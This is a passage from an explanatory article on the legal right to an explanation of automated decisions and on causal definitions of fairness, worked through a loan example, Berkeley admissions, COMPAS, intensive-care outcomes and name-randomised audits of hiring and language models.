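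If a firm says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't apply a general rule that denies people access whenever trade secrets are at stake.

### Would the nearest input be enough?

The bank could tell the refused loan applicant that it would have approved the loan with savings of 30,000. This explanation is short, clear and true of the bank's rule, and it is the kind of information the Court mentioned. But it doesn't show that the bank also used the applicant's salary. People must be able to understand which of their data a firm used, so giving only the nearest input that would have changed the decision will often be too little. A safer explanation would list all the data the bank used and show how changes in each would affect the result,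 for example that a salary of 100,000 would also have been enough.

A counterfactual explanation might not have been enough for CK, because a nearby input with a better result wouldn't show why she had two conflicting assessments. The score she received suggested good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal apparently did not. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain this difference if the Austrian court confirmed it.

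A recipient without access to the model can't easily check a counterfactual explanation. Slack and colleagues manipulated models so that their explanations were valid but left out much easier ways to change the decision. A court or regulator with access to the model could look for these. The ruling doesn't require firms to predict what would happen if someone acted on an explanation, so a bank could comply and still give an applicant poor guidance on what to do next.

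Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects a person. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right can apply when a human makes the final decision. The leasing industry association Leaseurope notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

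It is unclear how much people can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But an amendment published that July postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, a bank might argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

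An explanation that gives only the nearest input that would have changed the model's output would probably cover only part of what Article 86 requires. If a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a score, the amount of savings that would have raised the score above the threshold is relevant, but the applicant would also need to know whether the officer simply followed the score or had other reasons to refuse.

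## Causal fairness measured from observational data

Applicants who receive an explanation for a refusal may still not know whether their sex or race made a difference. Investigators often start from a statistical gap, such as a difference between two groups' approval rates, but very different causes can produce the same gap.

Admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, are the best-known example. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) reports that, in a data set of 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5 per cent of the men and 30.4 per cent of the women. But women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) notes that, among people who applied to the same department, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men.

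*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) compares two possible explanations of a gap in admission rates between men and women. Two hypothetical colleges illustrate them. At both, 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments, and the rest apply to arts departments. The first college ignores gender and admits 80 per cent of science applicants and 10 per cent of arts applicants, so it admits 59 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. The second ignores department and admits 24 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. The gap is 14 percentage points at both colleges, although only the second uses gender to decide whom to admit.

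Records for each department would distinguish these two colleges, but records aren't always enough. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal graphs can produce the same data on group, features, outcomes and predictions, even though only one contains an objectionable influence. This can happen only if some variables are independent when the graph doesn't imply that they are. They argue that such independence is common with predictors, because designers may deliberately make one influence cancel another.

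### The same applicant in another group

We can add a protected attribute A to the loan example, with a value of 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Suppose that

S = 70,000 + 10,000A + V,

where V collects everything else that affects a person's salary. Savings are still B = 0.3S + U, and V and U don't depend on A. The refused applicant has A = 0 and V = 5,000, and so earns 75,000. With A = 1 and the same V and U, the applicant would earn 85,000, have 28,000 in savings and score 225,000, so the bank would approve the loan. Of the extra 25,000 points, 10,000 come from the salary itself and 15,000 from the savings. The applicant's group therefore made the difference, although the bank's rule never uses A.

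Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction Ŷ as counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y ∣ X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y, all features x and any other group a′. Here U stands for all of a person's background factors, including V in the loan example. Both sides describe the same people, who belong to group a and have features x. The left side gives their predictions in their actual group. The right side gives the predictions they would have received in group a′, with the same background factors but with new values for everything that group affects.

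The bank's rule fails this test. Written in terms of causes, the score is

S + 5B = 175,000 + 25,000A + 2.5V + 5U.

To reach 225,000, someone with A = 0 needs 2.5V + 5U to be at least 50,000, while someone with A = 1 needs only 25,000. Kusner and colleagues show that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that A doesn't affect. The bank could therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness by applying either threshold for 2.5V + 5U to everyone. The refused applicant has exactly 25,000 and would get the loan under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

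A fair rule may need to use the protected attribute A, because the bank can't work out V from a salary without it. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but don't drive more aggressively, so charging more for red cars is unfair to them. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can separate the effect of race on car choice from the effect of aggression.

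They also argue against requiring only that A has no effect on average, because a rule could meet that requirement while strongly favouring half the people in a group and strongly harming the other half.

### Two verdicts from the same records

We reached the verdict on the bank by assuming that the applicant's V would stay the same in the other group. Suppose instead that V changes sign, so that people who earn more than average in one group would have earned less than average in the other. If V is distributed symmetrically around zero, the bank's records would look the same under either assumption. But with A = 1 the applicant would then earn 80,000 − 5,000 = 75,000, the same as before, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

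Plečko and Bareinboim use a similar change of sign to show that counterfactual fairness generally can't be identified from observational data when the attribute affects other features, even if the graph is known. Kusner and colleagues accept that no experiment could confirm all the equations. They recommend treating a causal model as a conjecture and revising it when new data contradict it.

This dependence on assumptions explains a dispute about whether the definition adds anything to demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions in each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactually fair rules satisfy demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any rule that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the first claim for the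 Berkeley example, provided there is no confounding.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any rule that satisfies demographic parity, some causal model fits the data but makes the rule counterfactually unfair. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns at least 5,000 more than their group's average. It approves the same share of each group. If each applicant's difference from the average would be the same in the other group, the rule is also counterfactually fair. If the difference would change sign, an applicant who earns 5,000 above average would have earned 5,000 below average in the other group, and the bank would have refused them. Silva is right that the definitions differ, but the bank's records alone can't show which of these two models is true.

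### Which paths are acceptable?

If counterfactual fairness requires equal admission rates for men and women at Berkeley, it rules out even a gap that arises entirely because they apply to different departments. Many people would accept that gap, so several researchers judge each path from the protected attribute to the decision separately.

Kilbertus and colleagues let an analyst mark a variable as "resolving" if the attribute influences it in an acceptable way. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If salary is resolving, the bank's rule shows no unresolved discrimination, because the attribute affects the score only through salary. If only savings are resolving, the rule does show it, because the attribute also affects the score along a path through salary that bypasses savings.

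They also offer a more permissive test, which objects only to paths through a "proxy", such as a person's name. A prediction R passes if

P(R ∣ do(P = p)) = P(R ∣ do(P = p′))

for any two values of the proxy P. One advantage is that people can imagine changing a name more easily than changing a person's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that "a change of race" can be shorthand for many more specific changes, even if nobody could make them all at once.

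Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along paths that society disallows. For the direct path, they measure

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)],

where M(a′) is the value the mediators would have in group a′. This is the same quantity that Vig and colleagues calculated for neurons. It also fits a US court's description of employment discrimination, which asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and nothing else had changed.

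Chiappa and Gillam apply the idea to individual decisions. Their path-specific counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. In the loan example, the result depends on which paths count as unfair:

| Paths judged unfair | Salary counted | Savings counted | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
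| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | Refuse |
| Through salary itself | 85,000 | 25,000 | 210,000 | Refuse |
| Through savings | 75,000 | 28,000 | 215,000 | Refuse |
| Both | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | Approve |

Perfect knowledge of the equations would not show which row is right. The bank might argue that salary and savings help to predict repayment, so neither path is unfair. A critic might answer that employers' discrimination causes the salary gap, and that the bank shouldn't pass on its effects. Kusner and colleagues agree with the critic in a similar case, where prejudiced employers make some people more likely to default. In that case, even a perfect forecast of default would be counterfactually unfair.

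Nabi and Shpitser point out that the same path can be acceptable in one job and not in another. For example, an employer may require a strength test for builders but shouldn't require one for accountants. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a path may be only partly fair, and that deciding this takes ethical and sociological judgment. In an example from *Mind the Gap* (2024) about automated predictions of reoffending, an imagined court makes the choice by ruling that some effects count as business necessity. The statistics then show whether the remaining effects break the rules.

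### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

In 2018, Zhang and Bareinboim published a formula that splits a gap in outcomes between two groups, x₀ and x₁, into three parts. Y(x₁) is the outcome a person would have in group x₁, and W(x₀) is the values the mediators would have in group x₀.

| Part | Formula | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) − Y(x₀) ∣ x₀] | Group, with the mediators held fixed |
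| Indirect | E[Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, W(x₀)) ∣ x₀] | The change in the mediators |
| Spurious | E[Y(x₁) ∣ x₁] − E[Y(x₁) ∣ x₀] | Other differences between the people in the two groups |

The three parts add up to E[Y ∣ x₁] − E[Y ∣ x₀]. In the loan example, the groups' average scores differ by 25,000, and the whole gap is indirect because A affects the score only through salary and savings. Suppose the second group is also older on average, which adds another 1,000 to its average savings. The gap grows to 30,000, and 5,000 of it is spurious because group membership does not affect age.

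Plečko and Bareinboim developed a general framework for measuring causal fairness from observational data in 2022. Their standard fairness model sorts variables into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. Analysts don't have to work out how the mediators affect one another, but they must assume that no hidden confounders connect these sets of variables.

The framework can also be used to express two doctrines of discrimination law in causal terms. Disparate treatment concerns direct effects, while disparate impact concerns apparently neutral practices that harm a group through indirect or spurious routes, unless business necessity justifies them.

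The framework treats spurious effects differently than counterfactual fairness does, which allows a decision to use anything that the protected attribute doesn't cause. Plečko and Bareinboim object that a lender could then reject people because of where they live, if location is correlated with race but neither causes the other. To address a related problem, Kusner and colleagues propose also protecting the causes of a protected attribute, such as the race of a person's mother. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that analysts rarely have data on all those causes.

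### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked them against whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as high risk.

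Nabi and Shpitser used these data to build their own predictor of reoffending. In their graph, race affects reoffending both directly and through prior convictions, while age and sex are background variables. For illustration, they treated the path through convictions as fair. Changing a defendant's race from white to black while holding convictions fixed multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3.

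They also tried to measure discrimination in COMPAS itself and reported a direct effect of 2.1, which they described as severe. This evidence is weaker because they lacked the tool's formula and some of its inputs, such as family history and social status. "Direct" here means only that an effect bypasses the mediators in the graph, so if race is linked to the score through an input missing from the graph, the analysis may count that link as direct.

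*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates ranges for such effects instead of single values. It reports racial bias in COMPAS scores through a spurious path and suggests this may explain the difference in error rates. The two analyses used different methods and assumptions, so they don't settle how race and the scores are connected.

### Deaths in intensive care

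Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, studied 1,035,890 intensive-care patients in Australia, including 38,736 Indigenous patients. They also studied 38,844 white and African-American patients at a hospital in Boston. The confounders in their graph are age, sex and, for the Australian data, socioeconomic status. The mediators are the reason for admission, the severity of illness and, for the Boston data, chronic health. The outcome is death in hospital.

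The table subtracts the minority group's death rate from the majority group's, in percentage points. Positive numbers therefore mean that minority patients fare better.

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The total gaps have opposite signs in Australia and Boston, but each component has the same sign in both places. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their risk of death. They were also more likely to arrive as emergencies and had worse chronic health, which raised it. With all recorded variables held equal, they were more likely to survive.

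Plečko and colleagues propose that the direct effect may reflect unequal access to ordinary medical care, rather than better hospital treatment of minority patients. If Indigenous Australians have worse access to such care, more of them may end up in intensive care with preventable problems. Those patients may be less ill than their records suggest, so more of them survive.

Census data support this idea. Indigenous people were 182 per cent more likely than others of the same age to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14 per cent less likely to do so for planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age and type of admission, the survival advantage tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). Minority patients were also more likely to return to intensive care. This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that differences in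 disease rates could also matter.

They suggest that minority patients are younger because chronic illness or poor access to care brings them to hospital earlier in life. If so, age at admission is partly a result of disadvantage, and some of the effect labelled spurious in the table should be counted as indirect.

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to survival over time, using the same Australian and New Zealand database. It again finds that the total gap is close to zero because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel. The indirect effect shrinks over time, while the spurious effect grows until day 180.

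### Training a model to be fair

Developers can also use a causal model to change the predictions. Kusner and colleagues did this when predicting first-year law-school grades, using data on 21,790 law students. They assumed that race and sex affect earlier grades, entrance exam scores and law-school grades. For their simplest fair predictor, they predicted each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex alone. They then predicted law-school grades using only the differences between the real and predicted values, which play the same role as V and U in the loan example.

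This predictor had a typical error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. A version based on an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge had an error of 0.929. The comparison may make the fair predictors look worse than they are, because it tests them against grades that the researchers consider biased.

Nabi and Shpitser instead fit the model that best explains the data while keeping the unfair effect within fixed limits:

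maximise L(data; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ estimated unfair effect ≤ ε₂.

L is the likelihood of the data and α stands for the model's parameters. In the reoffending example, keeping the odds ratio for the direct effect between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, whereas removing race lowered it to 64.0 per cent.

A new person's features still reflect the unfair world, so Nabi and Shpitser don't use all of them and instead average over the possible values of some mediators. This throws away information about the individual. Two applicants with the same background would get the same prediction even if one had unusually good qualifications for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute.

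Chiappa and Gillam try to keep that information. They estimate a person's background factors, recalculate the features with the protected attribute changed only along the unfair paths, and base the prediction on the corrected features. For the loan applicant, if both paths were unfair, they would use a salary of 85,000 and savings of 28,000. Someone must also choose the baseline group, and for the Berkeley data Chiappa and Gillam averaged over both sexes.

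Both teams tested their methods on census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. They aimed to remove the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status.

| Method | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | 82% | 72% |
| Chiappa and Gillam, 15,000 training steps | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Chiappa and Gillam, 20,000 training steps | 80.6% | 74.0% |

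The correction works only if the estimated background factors don't carry information about the protected attribute. Suppose one group saves 30 per cent of its salary and the other 10 per cent, but a bank assumes that everyone saves 30 per cent. It will underestimate U for the second group, treating its members as less thrifty than they are. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a penalty for differences between the groups' estimated factors. This made the factors more alike, but with too much training the corrected predictions became no better than those of a model that ignores the features.

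Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no overall gap is almost never enough to control the causal effects behind that gap. These effects can be large and still cancel out, as the intensive-care data show.

### Hidden confounders

All these methods can fail if the graph leaves out a common cause. Suppose having wealthy parents raises both salary and savings, so that people appear to save 30 cents of each extra dollar of salary when they really save 20. If the applicant had belonged to the other group, the extra 10,000 in salary would have added only 2,000 to their savings. Their score would have been 85,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 220,000, and the bank would still have refused the loan.

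*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus et al., 2019) introduces a way to measure how unfair a predictor could be if there is hidden confounding. An analyst chooses how strong that confounding might be, and the method searches for the confounding of that strength that would make the predictor most unfair. A small worst-case unfairness is reassuring, but if it is large, the claim of fairness depends on the assumption that there is no such confounder.

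In the experiments, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than ordinary predictors, even with strong confounding. This is a good reason not to give up on causal fairness just because the graph may be wrong. However, the method can't show how much confounding there really is, and judging that still takes knowledge of the subject.

When a confounder makes an unfair effect unidentifiable, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the confounder or a good substitute for it. If that isn't possible, they suggest limiting the effect along a larger set of paths that includes the unfair ones, which can sometimes be done. This works only if the effects along those paths all point in the same direction, because opposite effects could cancel out. They also suggest calculating the range of values for the unfair effect that fit the data. They reject deleting arrows from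 the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, since a correction based on a false graph may leave the real discrimination in place.

### People missing from the data

Data can also mislead because of who is in them. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, connect this problem to ignorability, which here means that people's group is independent of the outcomes they would have in each group.

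Suppose V is spread evenly between −15,000 and 15,000 in both groups, but only people who earn at least 75,000 apply for loans. Applicants with A = 0 have a V of at least 5,000 and earn 80,000 on average. Applicants with A = 1 need a V of only −5,000 or more and earn 85,000 on average. The bank's records therefore show a salary gap of 5,000, half the true effect.

An analyst who treated that gap as causal would conclude that the refused applicant would have earned 80,000 in the other group. With savings of 26,500, the score would be 212,500, and the bank would seem to have treated the applicant fairly. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

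The best remedy is information about people who are missing from the data. Plečko and colleagues could compare patients with the Australian population because their database covers 98 per cent of the country's intensive-care units. To make a similar comparison, a bank would need information about people who never applied.

### Fairness in language models

Researchers now apply counterfactual fairness to language models by changing demographic details in a prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) keeps the rest of the prompt the same and requires similar behaviour on the task, since two good answers can be worded differently. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a testing framework that generates such prompt variants and measures how similar the answers are in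 meaning. *COFT* (2026) applies a related requirement while the model generates text.

These tests have a major advantage over those that use past records, because researchers can run the model on both prompts. But they hold fixed everything that group membership may have affected, so they test only for a direct effect. Suppose a language model applies the bank's rule. If a tester changes only the applicant's group and leaves the salary at 75,000 and the savings at 25,000, the model refuses both versions and passes the test. It fails under Kusner and colleagues' definition, because with A = 1 the applicant would have had a higher salary and more savings.

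*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) aims for fuller counterfactuals, in which the other features change too. It considers using language models to supply the causal knowledge this requires, since their training data cover so many subjects. The results are approximations, because nobody can generally confirm the true causal model. A language model's estimate of how much more the applicant would have earned in the other group is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence from outside the language model.

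## Theorems and randomised audits that test causal fairness

A college that knows the true causal model of its applicants must still decide whether to enforce a causal definition of fairness. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that a college that enforces any one of several such definitions will almost always do worse on all its stated goals than it would under some other policy.

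### The dominance theorem

Their college has a limited number of places and wants its students to graduate and to be diverse. It values admitting an applicant with features x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted ∣ x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the minority group, otherwise 0).

People may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity. One policy strongly dominates another if everyone prefers it, whatever non-negative λ they use.

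Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places. Strong applicants have a 90 per cent chance of graduating and weak applicants a 30 per cent chance. The majority group has 50 strong and 50 weak applicants, and the minority group has 30 strong and 70 weak.

| Policy | Minority students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a lottery | 50 | 54 |
| Admit 45 strong majority applicants, 30 strong minority applicants and 25 weak minority applicants | 55 | 75 |

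The second policy is better on both goals, so nobody who cares only about these goals would choose the lottery.

The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two definitions based on what would happen to applicants under different decisions. Counterfactual equalised odds requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not. Conditional principal fairness requires equal rates across groups among people who match each other on both the outcome they would have if admitted and the outcome they would have if rejected.

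The main conditions are:

- Everyone whose preferences count ranks the applicants within each group in the same order, and agrees on which applicants are worth admitting at all.
- The values of u are spread smoothly, so no large set of applicants ties. For path-specific fairness, this must also hold jointly for the values that applicants would have in each group.
- The population is not one of a set of rare exceptions, which have probability zero in roughly the same sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

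The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must admit the best applicants in each group, down to some cut-off. With two groups, the college must choose two cut-offs. Once it sets one, the number of places determines the other, so a single fairness requirement is enough to determine both. But each definition imposes more than one requirement. Equalised odds, for example, has one for people who would graduate and another for people who would not. The same cut-offs could satisfy both by chance, but after a slight change in the population they no longer would.

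Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the argument also applies to ordinary equalised odds, which involves no counterfactuals. The problem therefore comes from adding equality requirements to a policy, not from causal reasoning itself.

### When fairness requires a lottery

Counterfactual fairness can have a more extreme consequence, forcing a college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, however well prepared they are. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and that a person with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, p. Fairness requires p to equal the average chance among the scores this applicant might have had in the other group. None of those chances is above p, so they must all equal p. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the first group also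 has chance p.

If the college also considered age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

This result doesn't apply if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same amount. The college could then use two cut-offs that differ by that amount. The loan example relies on this kind of assumption, since it adds exactly 10,000 to everyone's salary in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

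They also simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that could admit half of them. A third belonged to a minority group whose educational opportunities were on average one standard deviation worse, which lowered their academic preparation and test scores. With λ = 1/4, the college valued four additional minority admissions as much as one additional graduate. They calculated the best policy under each causal definition and, for each, found an alternative that would admit more minority students and produce more graduates. Counterfactual fairness and their version of path-specific fairness both required a lottery giving every applicant a 50 per cent chance of admission, which would admit about 16,700 minority applicants.

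### Replies to the theorem

The theorem depends on how the formula for u represents the college's goals. A college might also value treating each applicant as it would have if they belonged to another group. The formula leaves this out, so a policy with more graduates and more diversity could still be worse by the college's own standards. Someone who holds this view can accept the proof without concluding that the definitions are harmful.

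Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend putting preferences such as diversity into the goal and then choosing the best policy without further constraints. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, agree that fairness belongs in the goal but want a principled way to set its weight. They first ask which features are legitimate grounds for a decision. Under their definition, a goal is fair if someone who already knew those features would gain nothing from also knowing the protected attribute.

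Jørgensen and colleagues describe an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers and so prefers people who will work more hours. The employer might use the applications to guess who will take parental leave. Counterfactual fairness allows this because future leave has no effect on an application written earlier. They would instead change the employer's goal by adjusting working hours for parental leave.

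In their own admissions simulation, also with 100,000 applicants and half admitted, they treated test scores as the legitimate feature. This led to a small bonus for minority applicants:

| | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |
| All students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |

The college would have 97 fewer graduates overall but 394 more from the minority group. But this weight is only as well justified as the college's choice of legitimate feature. If the college had chosen graduation instead of test scores, its original goal would already have counted as fair.

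Another reply is that predictions differ from decisions. Silva, who helped develop counterfactual fairness, points out that a college can make counterfactually fair predictions of grades and then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group, when deciding whom to admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply counterfactual fairness to the decisions themselves.

The recorded outcomes may also be biased. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) added an artificial protected attribute to census data on income and then distorted the data in several ways. When they made some of the recorded outcomes wrong for one group, an ordinary model was more accurate than a counterfactually fair one on the distorted data (82.8 against 77.0 per cent) but less accurate on the undistorted data (80.3 against 82.0 per cent).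 *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also argues that the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy depends on the data used to measure accuracy.

This reply works only if the bias is in the records. If a group graduates less often because its members had worse schools, correct records will also show the lower rate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) measured, for each causal path, how much accuracy a model loses when it may not use the effect along that path. On several real data sets, fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension.

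### Is counterfactual fairness just equal acceptance rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter's proof that equal acceptance rates are basically enough for counterfactual fairness has three steps:

1. Take a predictor whose predictions have the same distribution in every group.
2. Treat each person's prediction as their background factor, U.
3. Define a new predictor that simply returns U. A change of group doesn't affect background factors, so the prediction stays the same.

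Silva rejects step 2. A background factor is supposed to represent real causes that would stay the same if the person's group were different. A number calculated from someone's salary and group doesn't qualify just because its distribution is the same in both groups.

The earlier bank example covered two extremes, in which an applicant's distance from the group average either stayed the same or changed sign. To see some cases in between, suppose salaries follow a normal distribution in each group, and the bank approves everyone who earns at least one standard deviation more than their group's average. Let ρ be the correlation between the salaries a person would have in the two groups. An applicant who is exactly one standard deviation above average gets the loan. These are the chances that the same person would have got it in the other group:

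| ρ | Chance of approval in the other group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0 | 16% |

The acceptance rates are equal in every row, but the rule is counterfactually fair only in the first.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they start with only a predictor and build a causal model to suit it. They and Silva therefore disagree about whether the causal model has to describe the world. If it doesn't, their proof works, but "counterfactually fair" then means little more than "has equal acceptance rates". Silva's reading, that it does, is closer to the purpose of the definition, which is about how real people are treated.

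Both sides agree about the reverse claim in simple cases. If background factors are independent of group and a prediction depends only on those factors, acceptance rates must be equal across groups. Kusner and colleagues noted in 2017 that this can be used to disprove a model's assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* uses the same idea to test counterfactual fairness when there is no confounding. Unequal rates can then show that a rule is unfair by this definition, but a rule with equal rates may still be unfair.

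Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for equalising predictions were fairer, faster and more accurate than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on several data sets. Silva objects that they changed one of the existing methods so much that it was no longer the same method. The original uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Rosenblatt and Witter thought such features were too rare, so they used every feature except the protected attribute itself.

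Anthis and Veitch show that counterfactual fairness can match different group measures, depending on how the data became biased:

| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recorded outcomes | Race affects which crimes the police record, but not who commits them | Demographic parity: equal rates of favourable predictions |
| Selection by outcome | Medical records cover only people who had a test, and both illness and wealth make a test more likely | Equalised odds: equal rates among people with the same outcome |
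| Selection by features | A bank has data only on its customers, and both finances and group affect who becomes one | Calibration: people with the same prediction have the same outcomes in each group |

In their experiments, the counterfactually fair predictor gave favourable predictions to the groups at nearly identical rates when the bias came from errors in recorded outcomes. When the bias came from the two types of selection, the rates differed by 13 and 14 percentage points. This is further evidence that counterfactual fairness is not the same as demographic parity.

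These equivalences require that group membership shares no causes with the other variables, that no effects cancel out exactly, and that group membership affects the outcome neither directly nor through the features. The last condition rules out many important cases. In the loan example, group membership affects salary, which probably affects whether people repay.

### Can one change a person's race or sex?

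All these definitions refer to what would have happened if someone had belonged to another group. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that such statements are often based on a misunderstanding of what a social group is.

Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one can change each causal relationship without disturbing the others. To find the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, an analyst imagines changing applicants' sex while holding their choice of department fixed. This treats sex as a trait that a person has independently of the things it causes, such as the choice of department.

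Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. In chess, moving diagonally is part of being a bishop, not an effect of being one, so it makes no sense to ask how a bishop would do if it moved like a rook. Similarly, if expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what it means to be a woman in some society, an analyst can't remove them and still be studying the same category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagramming what makes up a social group, then debating which ways of acting on those features are wrong.

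Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that it is unclear which imagined world to compare with the real one. They discuss the claim that a woman called Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. Whether this is true can depend on what one thinks should stay the same in the imagined world. Anthis and Veitch describe a similar problem with a Black defendant, who might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one if he had been white. Kasirzadeh and Smart want researchers to state such choices openly.

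Silva calls one version of the objection a "zombie" argument. It claims that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many aspects, which no single intervention could control. That doesn't follow, since one aspect, such as where someone grew up, could still have effects. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a different argument, about what belongs to the category. Their argument is strongest against estimates of what someone's whole life would have been like in another group.

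It is weaker against the narrower question of how a decision-maker would respond to a different signal of race or sex. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention experiments that change what the decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a job application.

### How a randomised audit works

In a typical audit, researchers write job applications and assign the names at random. The estimand is

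E[decision ∣ do(name = Emily)] − E[decision ∣ do(name = Lakisha)].

Because the name is assigned at random, it shares no causes with the applicant's qualifications or the employer's habits. Any systematic difference in decisions must therefore come from the name. This inference requires neither a causal graph of society nor an assumption about what Emily would have been like as Lakisha.

With human employers, researchers usually compare averages, because an employer who received two versions of the same application would notice. With a language model, researchers can submit both versions in separate conversations and compare the decisions directly. If the model's output is partly random, they need to repeat each test.

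An audit that randomises names measures the effect of the name, which may signal age, religion or social class as well as race. Using many names for each group makes the result depend less on any one name, but it doesn't help if all the names in a group share the same extra signal. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which studies how names affect résumé summaries, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Changing "he" to "she" in a reference letter signals sex more specifically, but there is no equivalent for race.

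Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend their criticism to most interpretations of audits. They could accept that a name changed a decision and still deny that the experiment had isolated race. They argue that explaining why the response is discrimination also requires knowing what the name means to people.

### Audits of language models

Such audits can be large enough to detect very small effects. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 6,006 real job advertisements and four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and sex, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Another 48,048 pairs compare men's and women's names. If a model's decision differed in 5 per cent of the 24,024 pairs, and the pairs were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap between the two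 groups of more than 0.3 percentage points.

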